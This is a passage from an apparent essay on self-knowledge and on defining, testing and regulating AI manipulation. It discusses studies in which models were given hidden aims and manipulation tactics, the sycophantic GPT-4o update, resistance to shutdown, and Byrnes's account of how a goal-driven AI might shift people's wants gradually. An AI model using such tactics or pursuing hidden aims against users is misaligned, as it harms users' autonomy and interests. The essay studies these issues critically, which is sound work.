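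This student knows herself better than she knows music. She knows that symphonies bore her and why she signed up. At a concert, the wristband might show her enjoyment at 15 and admiration for a friend as her main motive. Both readings could be true without giving her a reason to leave. The danger is that she concludes her taste is fixed, or that a system serving her current preferences treats it as fixed and stops suggesting symphonies. The system's behavior would be a case of the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. Tuning could raise her enjoyment to 90 by the interval. She would then love the symphony but hear no more in it than before, although she had wanted to hear more.

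L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* deals with choices such as whether to have a child. Paul argues that such an experience can teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way, and can also change what she cares about most. This causes trouble for the standard theory of rational choice, which compares options by their expected value:

$$EV=\sum_i p_i v_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of an outcome and $v_i$ is its value to the person choosing. A woman without children may have good estimates of the probabilities. But on Paul's view, she can't assign the values, because she doesn't know what being a mother would be like for her, and what she cares about may change once she is one.

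A very good system might predict that she would rate her life at 85 as a mother and 70 otherwise. Some of Paul's critics think such evidence from other people's lives is enough for a rational choice. Paul worries that someone who relied on it alone would no longer be choosing by her own judgment. The forecast also has the same problem as Bob's approval of conspiracy theories, because the experience of motherhood would create the person who gives the rating of 85.

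Even if her ignorance is unavoidable, the choice may not depend on it. Paul suggests that people can choose partly by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. For someone who chooses this way, a forecast would spoil a little of the discovery, though a rating of 85 conveys almost nothing of what it is like to hold one's own child. Tuning would take away more of it if it kept the new mother's preferences as they were, because she would have much less to discover.

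### Moral motives

Kant held that people can never be certain they have acted purely out of duty, because however carefully they examine themselves, a hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause. Yet he also held that people have a duty to know themselves, and wrote that the way to godliness leads through "the hell of self-cognition". Halper explains in *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue* that this looks like a contradiction because Kant also thought people can have a duty to do something only if they can do it.

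Halper resolves this by arguing that the limit applies only to moral success. Acting purely from duty requires a cause outside the world of experience, and no theory explains how such a cause could affect that world. Selfishness requires no such cause, so people can discover it in themselves. Halper takes an example from Emer O'Hagan. A woman who believes in helping others sees her colleague Ted struggling to open his office door while carrying books and coffee. She notices that she will miss the lift if she helps, and it suddenly seems to her that she has no duty to help Ted, since he would never go out of his way for her. On reflection, she can discover that she was being selfish.

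Anastasia Berg takes nearly the opposite view, that people who act from duty know they are doing so, because they must be conscious of the moral law to act from it. Halper replies that someone can feel respect for the moral law as she acts without that respect causing her action. The reply seems right even if one has no interest in Kant's metaphysics.

Kant treats ignorance of oneself as a limit, not as something useful, and wants people to keep examining themselves. The wristband could help, for instance by showing that Ted's colleague holds doors only when their manager is watching. On Halper's reading, no instrument could certify that her motive was pure, since instruments detect only events within experience. Even if one could, she shouldn't consult it while holding the door, because she would be thinking about her own goodness instead of Ted. Moral action may therefore need some inattention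 to oneself. Tuning could make her eager to help everybody, which would be good for Ted, but for Kant, an act done only from inclination has no moral worth.

### Taste and creative work

Elster thinks bravura and narcissism constantly tempt artists. Both seem to involve aiming at an effect on the audience or on the artist's self-image at the expense of the work.

*Freedom's Spontaneity* (Gingerich, 2018) describes an experience of "spontaneous freedom", in which people's actions seem to come from them and yet don't seem settled in advance, either by their own plans and chosen identities or by other people's decisions. Gingerich argues that art of the kind Kant called "genius" requires this experience. Spontaneous freedom conflicts with theories, such as Christine Korsgaard's, in which a good agent makes herself who she is through deliberation and planning.

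A pianist who is improvising therefore shouldn't feel that the next bar is already fixed. She needs to pay no attention to her influences while she plays, but afterwards she can study the recording and discover that half of it came from Chopin. A program that displayed its prediction of her next phrase would interfere with her improvising, much as the assistant's suggestions interfered with the work of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed.

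A prediction she never saw would not change the experience itself. But Gingerich also argues that when institutions make people's lives feel predictable, people may come to see their futures as decided by others. Just knowing that a company had forecast everything she would ever play might have that effect. There are gentler ways to encourage spontaneity, such as Gingerich's example of games, which often produce some of this freedom even though nobody can produce it at will.

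Creative work probably needs privacy more than anything else discussed here does. Most people write bad drafts before good ones, and they would start writing for anyone else who could read or score every draft.

Taste needs less protection. Ruth can know how her love of Chopin began and still hear what she has always heard in the music. Live readings of her enjoyment are a bigger threat. If the wristband rated her enjoyment at 80 halfway through the nocturne, she would pay attention to herself instead of to Chopin. The number might also move her own judgement closer to it, as the made-up predictions did in the television experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues.

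### Living with a mind one can't see through

The philosopher Francey Russell would find this defence of not knowing oneself too modest. *Self-Opacity, Human Agency, and Ethics* (2017) argues that self-opacity, in which some of a person's motives, feelings and reasons are hidden from her, is a permanent feature of human agency and can be good for people. Russell argues that because humans are animals and depend on one another, there is always more to a person than she could examine and endorse. Russell criticises the ideal of an agent who steps back from her desires, tests them by reason and endorses the ones that pass. Russell finds versions of this ideal in Korsgaard, Frankfurt and Moran, and thinks it makes people sound like consumers choosing products.

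Russell's best example comes from the philosopher Barbara Herman. While criticising her son, Herman hears her mother's anxieties in her own voice. She can't endorse the anxiety, but she can't dismiss it as foreign either, because it is connected to things she likes about herself as a parent. Russell contrasts this with anxiety caused by a medicine, which doesn't reflect who someone is and can be managed by taking the pill at another time. Herman's anxiety belongs to what Russell calls an orientation, a habitual way of seeing and responding that is hard for a person to notice because it shapes what she notices. She can't simply decide to get rid of the anxiety, but she can find out what she wants by paying attention to it.

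Russell's *Opacity* cites writers who found something attractive in not fully knowing oneself. Nietzsche called the command to know oneself "almost malicious". The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch wanted more appreciation of "the opacity of persons". D. H. Lawrence wrote that his soul was "a dark forest" and his known self only a little clearing in it. He wrote that he had to have the courage to let strange gods come out of the forest into the clearing and go again.

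Lawrence is describing his own experience, and he treats the forest as his although he can't see into it. Russell thinks this answers McGeer and Bilgrami's shared worry that anyone who doubts people's self-knowledge must treat them as patients to be managed. A person can take responsibility for a mind she will never fully know. Russell thinks this outlook also allows for curiosity, humility and compassion. At the start of Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage*, Johan lists his merits to an interviewer, while his wife Marianne struggles to describe herself. Years later, he is less sure of himself, she is more at ease with not knowing who she is, and they are kinder to each other.

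Russell makes a convincing case that people can live well with self-opacity, but it is less clear that the opacity itself benefits them. Herman is better off for having heard her mother's voice in her own, and hearing it meant becoming a little less opaque to herself. Russell answers that how people learn such things matters too, because an unexpected and unwelcome discovery also teaches them that they aren't self-sufficient. A message from the wristband that she was repeating her mother's pattern would give Herman the fact without the shock of hearing it in her own voice, but that would be a smaller loss than never finding out.

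*Self-ignorance and Self-improvement* goes further, drawing on Jean-Paul Sartre to argue that people feel free only because they can surprise themselves, and that they would lose this feeling if they knew themselves completely. This may be true of someone who could foresee all her own decisions. But on Moran's account, even if Martin understood every motive he has ever had, he would still have to make up his mind about his job.

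### Why people should look anyway

Cassam rejects the grander claims about the value of self-knowledge. He argues that a person can be authentic without it, which some philosophers deny. His example is a fastidious teenager called Woody, who litters the cinema floor with popcorn to fit in with his friends and cringes inwardly as he does it. To be authentic, Woody only has to stop pretending, and he can do that without knowing that he is fastidious. Similarly, an honest person can pay her taxes because cheating is wrong, without thinking about what sort of person she is.

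Cassam argues that self-knowledge is still valuable because it usually helps people live well. A coward who knows that he is one won't join the army. Someone who learns that people ignore her because she is unassertive can take a course to become more assertive. Cassam accepts that mild illusions about oneself are sometimes useful and that seeking self-knowledge is sometimes not worth it, but he thinks self-knowledge is beneficial on the whole. His view explains Joan's case better than Russell's does, because it allows that her false confidence may serve her well until she takes up stand-up comedy.

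Manipulation is another reason to want self-knowledge. The video app can keep Ruth watching on Sunday nights because its records reveal a weakness that she doesn't know she has. If she knew, she could leave her phone in another room. Her ignorance did her little harm while nobody else knew either, but it became a liability once a company could profit from it. So even if Russell is right about the value of self-opacity, companies have no excuse for withholding what their records show about people from those people.

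Knowing about an influence doesn't always stop it, as with Zaire's advertisements and the biased writing assistants. But the fact about Sunday nights gives Ruth something specific to do, which a general warning doesn't.

Most of these activities need inattention and only a few need ignorance, so a wristband could avoid most of the damage by giving readings only to Ruth, only when she asked, and only after the event. People like Joan might sensibly choose not to ask. Tuning is harder to make safe, because in nearly every case it would stop a feeling from responding to what it is supposed to respond to, whether that is Grace's behaviour or the music.

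### What others may compute, and a world that resists

Even if Ruth never asked for a reading, the company behind the wristband would have it. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt is concerned with this kind of knowledge. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), she argues that privacy should protect what is "uncountable, incalculable or incomputable" about individual people, because identity develops through relationships with other people and with technology, and stays partly indeterminate.

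This is a claim about what others may do with a person, and it would hold even if she knew herself completely. Hiding her name doesn't satisfy it either. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that it is hard to tell whether a particular person's data went into them. In slides from 2019, Hildebrandt lists the manipulability of individuals among the problems it doesn't solve. A company could learn from perfectly anonymous statistics that it is easy to keep people with certain habits watching on Sundays, and then use this on Ruth.

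The claim that a person is "incomputable" is safer as a rule about how to treat people: nobody should take a computed profile as the final truth about someone, even when it predicts her accurately. If the claim meant that no program could ever predict a person well, better models might prove it wrong.

Another argument is about what people need in order to think at all. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that people have beliefs and desires only because they take part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons, in which others can challenge them. John McDowell argues that thoughts are about the world only because people can perceive it and act in it with some success. Descartes worried that a demon might be feeding him nothing but illusions. Both views suggest the reply that a mind that had never been in contact with anything would have no thoughts at all, including false ones.

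The same reasoning would apply if AI gave each person a simulated world where everything, including the other people, did what she wanted. Nobody would contradict her, and she would never have to cope with anything. If Brandom or McDowell is right, she would eventually stop having thoughts, even happy ones. If defenders of such worlds replied that a simulation is a real environment for the person inside it, the demon's illusions would count as an environment too, and the reply to Descartes would fail.

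The conclusion depends on disputed theories of the mind, and it covers only people who never leave the simulation, even for dinner. Even for them, memories of an earlier life might be enough to keep them thinking. The conclusion also doesn't depend on whether people fully know themselves. Ruth could understand all her own motives and still have to struggle with a difficult nocturne, or she could fail to understand them while living in a world that obeyed her every wish.

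Tuning could also remove the resistance by changing Ruth's wishes to fit the world. The fox in the fable does something like this when he can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If the wristband took away Ruth's wish to play whenever a passage went badly, she would never be frustrated at the piano, but she wouldn't learn the passage either.

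## Tests, laws and the problem of defining manipulation

A regulator who wanted to ban a wristband that took away Ruth's wish to play the piano would need a definition of manipulation that covered the wristband but not piano teachers. Companies that test their models for manipulation also need a definition, to know what to measure. Philosophers have not agreed on one, so testers and lawmakers have chosen their own, and each misses some kinds of influence.

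### Counting techniques and changed minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around someone's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, think that an attempt at manipulation wrongs a person even if it fails, and that a successful attempt may also leave her worse off. They therefore measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques (its propensity) and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it (its efficacy).

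The paper lists eight manipulation techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt the people and institutions around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency.

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their position on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement before and after at least five exchanges with the model. The researchers gave two versions of the model the same hidden goal. They told one to use manipulative techniques and the other not to deceive anyone or make up information. A control group read information cards instead, which were also one-sided.

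Participants then made choices that seemed to involve real money. They could give up part of a bonus to support a campaign, stake an extra bonus on their investment strategy, or pay for a trial of the supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements were invented, but participants only learned this afterwards.

The table gives percentages calculated from the paper's counts. "Switched sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

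| | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model's largest effects by far were on investment. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may simply have helped people understand the technical details better than cards did. On health, participants found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because of its built-in caution about medical topics. The differences in donations and in payments for supplements could be due to chance.

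Using more techniques did not reliably change more minds. The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, where they appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other version, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three subjects, they differed significantly on three of the twelve outcomes, and the version told to manipulate had the larger effect each time.

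People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people and institutions. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt because people were already resisting.

Neither measure identifies manipulation by itself. Efficacy includes people who changed their minds because they heard a good argument, which is why the paper calls it "persuasive efficacy". Propensity leaves out any method that isn't on the list, such as the many factual claims that made chatbots persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, or true statements chosen to mislead. A model that teaches honestly and one that manipulates subtly could both score low on propensity and high on efficacy.

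It is also hard to tell whether a reply contains one of the techniques. The language model that did the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones. On some of the difficult examples, its agreement with outside experts was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ordinary people's agreement with the experts was about zero. This limits tools such as the one in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which labels an AI's manipulative tactics while someone is chatting with it, because the labels are only as accurate as the program that assigns them.

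Cheaper tests with simulated users seem to exaggerate how often models give manipulative replies. When another language model played the participant, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. Results from one country may not apply elsewhere. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were less likely to become more convinced of a view they already held, but more likely to act or spend money.

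### Agents with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead define manipulation by its aim, as covert influence in pursuit of a hidden objective. They gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a quarrel with a friend, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful trackers included one that probably didn't exist and one with a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. The harmful responses to the quarrel were to avoid the problem, vent, or blame oneself.

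Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral version tried to help. A manipulative version was scored on a secret scale that gave 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. A third version had the same aim plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. All three versions had some information about the participant's personality.

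In the purchases, about 60% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option with either manipulative version, compared with 28% or 36% with the neutral version (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional problems, about 42% shifted with either manipulative version and 13% with the neutral one. The psychological strategies therefore added little, as in the DeepMind study, but they made the agent easier to detect. In the purchases, 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% when the agent had only the hidden aim. Most people still called both manipulative versions helpful.

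The choices were hypothetical and the products had no brand names, so people had little reason to hold on to their first preference. The study still suggests that a company would only have to give a chatbot an aim that conflicts with the user's, and wouldn't need to teach it any tricks.

This definition works in the experiment because the researchers wrote the aim themselves and decided in advance which options were bad. In the case of Ruth's video feed, nobody wrote down an aim of making her give up the piano, and nobody can say as confidently that she chose the wrong hobby. A bad outcome alone does not show a hidden aim, since even the neutral chatbot left many people with worse choices than they began with.

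### What the European ban requires

The European Union's AI Act, a law that entered into force in August 2024, bans some manipulative AI systems outright. Under Article 5, a system has to meet three conditions before the ban applies:

- **Technique.** It uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- **Distortion of behaviour.** Its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. It must noticeably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
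- **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It too requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

The words "or its effect" are useful because they make the ban apply even if a company says it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's preamble adds that nobody needs to have intended the harm, and that the ban doesn't cover ordinary lawful advertising.

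Ruth's change of taste would almost certainly fall outside it too. She can see every video, so nothing about the feed is subliminal. The feed exploits her weakness on Sunday nights, but lawyers could argue about whether a program that learned this from viewing records does so "purposefully". The second condition is harder to meet, because she never decided to give up the piano. She made thousands of small choices about what to watch next, and she may have been well enough informed about each. Even if a court found that both conditions were met, losing interest in a hobby is unlikely to count as significant harm.

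Slow attachment to a companion chatbot comes closer. A chatbot that falsely hints that it has one more thing to say is using a deceptive technique, but in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment such a hint took up only a minute or so of people's time. Any harm would come from months of use. The preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time when it discusses vulnerable people. This would help a lonely user's case if loneliness counted as a "specific social situation", which is uncertain. A moderately warm assistant that never pleads or lies might not meet even the first condition, although Kirk and colleagues found that warmth can increase people's wish for AI companionship.

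A claimant would also have to show what she would have decided without the system, which experiments on groups can't establish for one person. Researchers can't easily test for the significant harm the law requires, either. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured lesser effects, because it would be wrong to cause participants significant harm. They add that many small harms to individuals could amount to a large one for society, which a law about significant harm to identifiable people may miss.

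The harm condition is still useful, because without it the ban might cover a novelist who uses AI to play on readers' fears, or an app that tricks people into going to bed on time. But the condition also means that the law deals best with sudden, measurable losses, such as when a chatbot talks someone out of her savings.

### Guidance and enforcement in late 2026

The bans have applied since February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on them that month, but these are not binding, and the courts have the final say on how to interpret the bans. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor were due to begin enforcing the bans on 2 August 2026. Since that date, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI. That rule is partly meant to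 reduce manipulation, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labelling flattering advice as coming from an AI did not significantly reduce its effect.

Developers of the most advanced models have a separate duty to address the risk of harmful manipulation. The Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine* (Stan, 2026). The power to evaluate models matters because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, companies rarely let outsiders study a system when the results might embarrass them. But the Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

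A ban is easier to write when it can name the forbidden product. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. An inspector can look at the image and check for consent. Unlike under the ban on manipulation, nobody has to work out what the victim would otherwise have decided or whether the harm was significant. Both bans carry the same maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

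### What developers promise

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe dangerous abilities to test for and what the company will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Six months later, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory.

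The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, as a way for people to misuse a model to cause large-scale harm. It also introduced lower thresholds for significant but less severe risks from weapons, AI research and misaligned models, but not from manipulation. The misuse part of the framework would not cover a recommender that Google itself trained to maximise watching time, since nobody would be misusing it.

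OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the main risks it tracks in its *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025, which kept three other categories. In the original 2023 framework, the highest level of persuasion risk described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, and said it would deal with the risk through its guidelines for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also created a second list for risks that might become severe but need more research, and persuasion was not among the examples it gave.

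In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but objected that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from watching for an extreme ability. A RAND Europe researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Nine days after the new framework's date, OpenAI began releasing the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The old persuasion category would probably not have caught it, since flattering people about their essays falls far short of getting almost anyone to act against their interests.

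OpenAI has since brought harmful manipulation back into its published commitments. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists manipulation as a key risk along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The company wrote the document to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, whose code of practice for advanced models names the same four risks. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. It seems to be assessing manipulation because the law requires it, having decided on its own criteria not to track it.

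Guidelines for how models should behave address everyday manipulation more directly. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to protect people's ability to reason for themselves and to encourage only reliance they would endorse on reflection. As a rough check, it says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about.

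That check would catch the agents in Sabour and colleagues' study, which could not have succeeded if they had admitted their aim. It would not catch influence that survives disclosure, such as the baby advertisements that worked on Zaire. Considering what people would endorse on reflection is sensible, but a system could influence that reflection too. Guidelines also don't guarantee that models will follow them. OpenAI's already included an instruction not to be sycophantic when the April 2025 update came out.

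### Is there a line to find?

These tests and rules assume that guiding someone really does differ from manipulating her, however hard the difference is to state. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that there is a difference precise enough for a very capable AI to respect. Byrnes is concerned with future systems built on principles like those of the human brain, not with today's chatbots. The argument runs roughly as follows:

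1. People can't predict each other's movements in detail, but they can often predict where those movements will end up. We don't know exactly how a man will reach for his coffee, but we know he will drink it. We explain this by saying that he wants the coffee, and we picture the want as starting in him, with no earlier cause.
2. We call someone manipulated when her action traces back to another person's will instead of her own. If a stranger lies to Ruth about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the result to the stranger.
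3. But no want starts from nothing. Hormones make people hungry, and upbringing, circumstances and other people's remarks shape even their deepest wishes.
4. The better a system understands these causes, the less use it has for the idea of a will that starts things by itself. It can foresee how each thing it might tell Ruth would change what she wants.
5. Such a system may therefore find no firm line between counsel and manipulation. If it also has strong goals of its own, a wish not to manipulate people may not restrain it.

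Byrnes supports the last step by pointing out that people who become good at influencing others mostly use the skill, and describe it as inspiration or leadership. Similarly, an AI with the goal of maximising pleasure might shift social norms gradually, with each change acceptable by the norms of the moment, until people welcomed a future that would once have horrified them.

The essay also rejects several ways of distinguishing manipulation from acceptable influence. Penalising an AI for changing what someone would have wanted if it had done nothing would discourage it from telling that person true facts, and so would minimising its overall impact. Having an AI give people information without caring what they end up wanting is a more attractive idea, but Byrnes thinks it would make the AI useless for explaining anything difficult. A good teacher notices where a pupil is confused and keeps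 trying until the pupil understands, and the pupil's beliefs and wants are too closely connected for the teacher to care only about the beliefs.

The third step is true, but it doesn't show that all causes are alike. When Ruth's friend told her that practising made her miserable, his remark affected her partly because it was true, and she could have checked it and disagreed, whereas the drug would have worked whatever the facts were. A system that understood Ruth perfectly could describe this difference better than we can. One commenter on the essay makes a similar point by defining deception without mentioning free will. A system deceives someone if it tells her falsehoods or half-truths that predictably give her false beliefs, and she then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the system's preferences.

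Byrnes accepts that researchers can define some related ideas precisely. But the most worrying cases, like Ruth's, need not involve a false belief.

### Tests of process

Another commenter proposes asking whether a change of mind is "legitimate", meaning that it comes from a process the person trusts to improve her opinions. People usually expect their later opinions to be better informed, so they would defer to those opinions now if they could. They make exceptions for times when they will be drunk or when someone is deliberately confusing them. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in what they want as legitimate. The test resembles Ammann's, with the advantage that the person can apply it beforehand.

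Byrnes finds the word "legitimate" more helpful than "not manipulative" but doesn't consider it a precise definition. The commenter agrees that what makes a process legitimate is probably as complicated as human values. Consent has a similar weakness. Someone who starts therapy agrees to let the therapist change her, which usually makes the influence acceptable. But when she consents, she is predicting that she will be glad of the change, and some people later conclude that their therapist manipulated them.

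A proposal from the Alignment Research Center is meant to stop an AI from winning approval for an action by changing the person who approves it. As one commenter explains it, the AI considers all the actions it could take and the different people its user would become after each. It acts only if those possible people, taken together, approve. Suppose the AI could show its user, Ruth, an advertisement that makes anyone who sees it want the world filled with paperclips. The version of Ruth who saw it would approve, but most of the other versions would not have seen it and would be appalled, so the AI would not show it to her.

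This protects Ruth against a single extraordinary trick. It works less well when many available actions push in the same direction. If nearly everything a video app could show her would make her like short videos more, most of her possible future selves will like them. Someone must also decide how much weight to give each possible self, which the proposal's supporters accept is difficult.

### Rules without a deep definition

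Some of the replies give up on separating manipulation from legitimate influence and instead limit what the AI may do. One would let an AI influence people's beliefs only on questions they have asked about, and the AI could not consider what they might do as a result. It would have to state any concern about the consequences openly. The AI could still explain a difficult subject, because it could aim to help someone understand the answer, but it couldn't choose its explanation to affect what that person did later.

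Another reply is to let the user decide what counts as manipulation. She tells the AI not to do anything she would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases so that she can object. If the AI admitted that it kept describing possible futures in ways that made pink ponies sound wonderful, she could let it continue or tell it to stop. The critic answers that a system that wanted ponies badly enough would arrange for her not to ask, or for someone more easily pleased to be in charge. The supporter thinks such a system would have failed at a more basic level, because it would not genuinely want to follow her instructions.

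They seem to be talking about different systems. If an AI really gives priority to its user's instructions, her judgement may be good enough even though she can't define manipulation. But if the AI has a stronger goal that depends on changing her, it can look for ways around any definition. Byrnes's argument is most convincing about the second kind of AI, and it is a reason not to build one.

This objection is weaker against rules for companies, because a regulator can apply them without relying on the AI's own idea of manipulation. A law could require a companion app to let users say goodbye without pressing them to stay, or forbid a firm from rewarding a recommender for changing its users' tastes. Inspectors could check the first rule by talking to the app and the second by examining the training records, and neither check would require a theory of the will. A list of forbidden tricks would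 always be incomplete, since a system rewarded for keeping people talking could learn a trick that wasn't on it. A rule about what the company may reward would cover new tricks too, but only if inspectors could recognise a reward for changing people when the company called it something else, such as long-term satisfaction.
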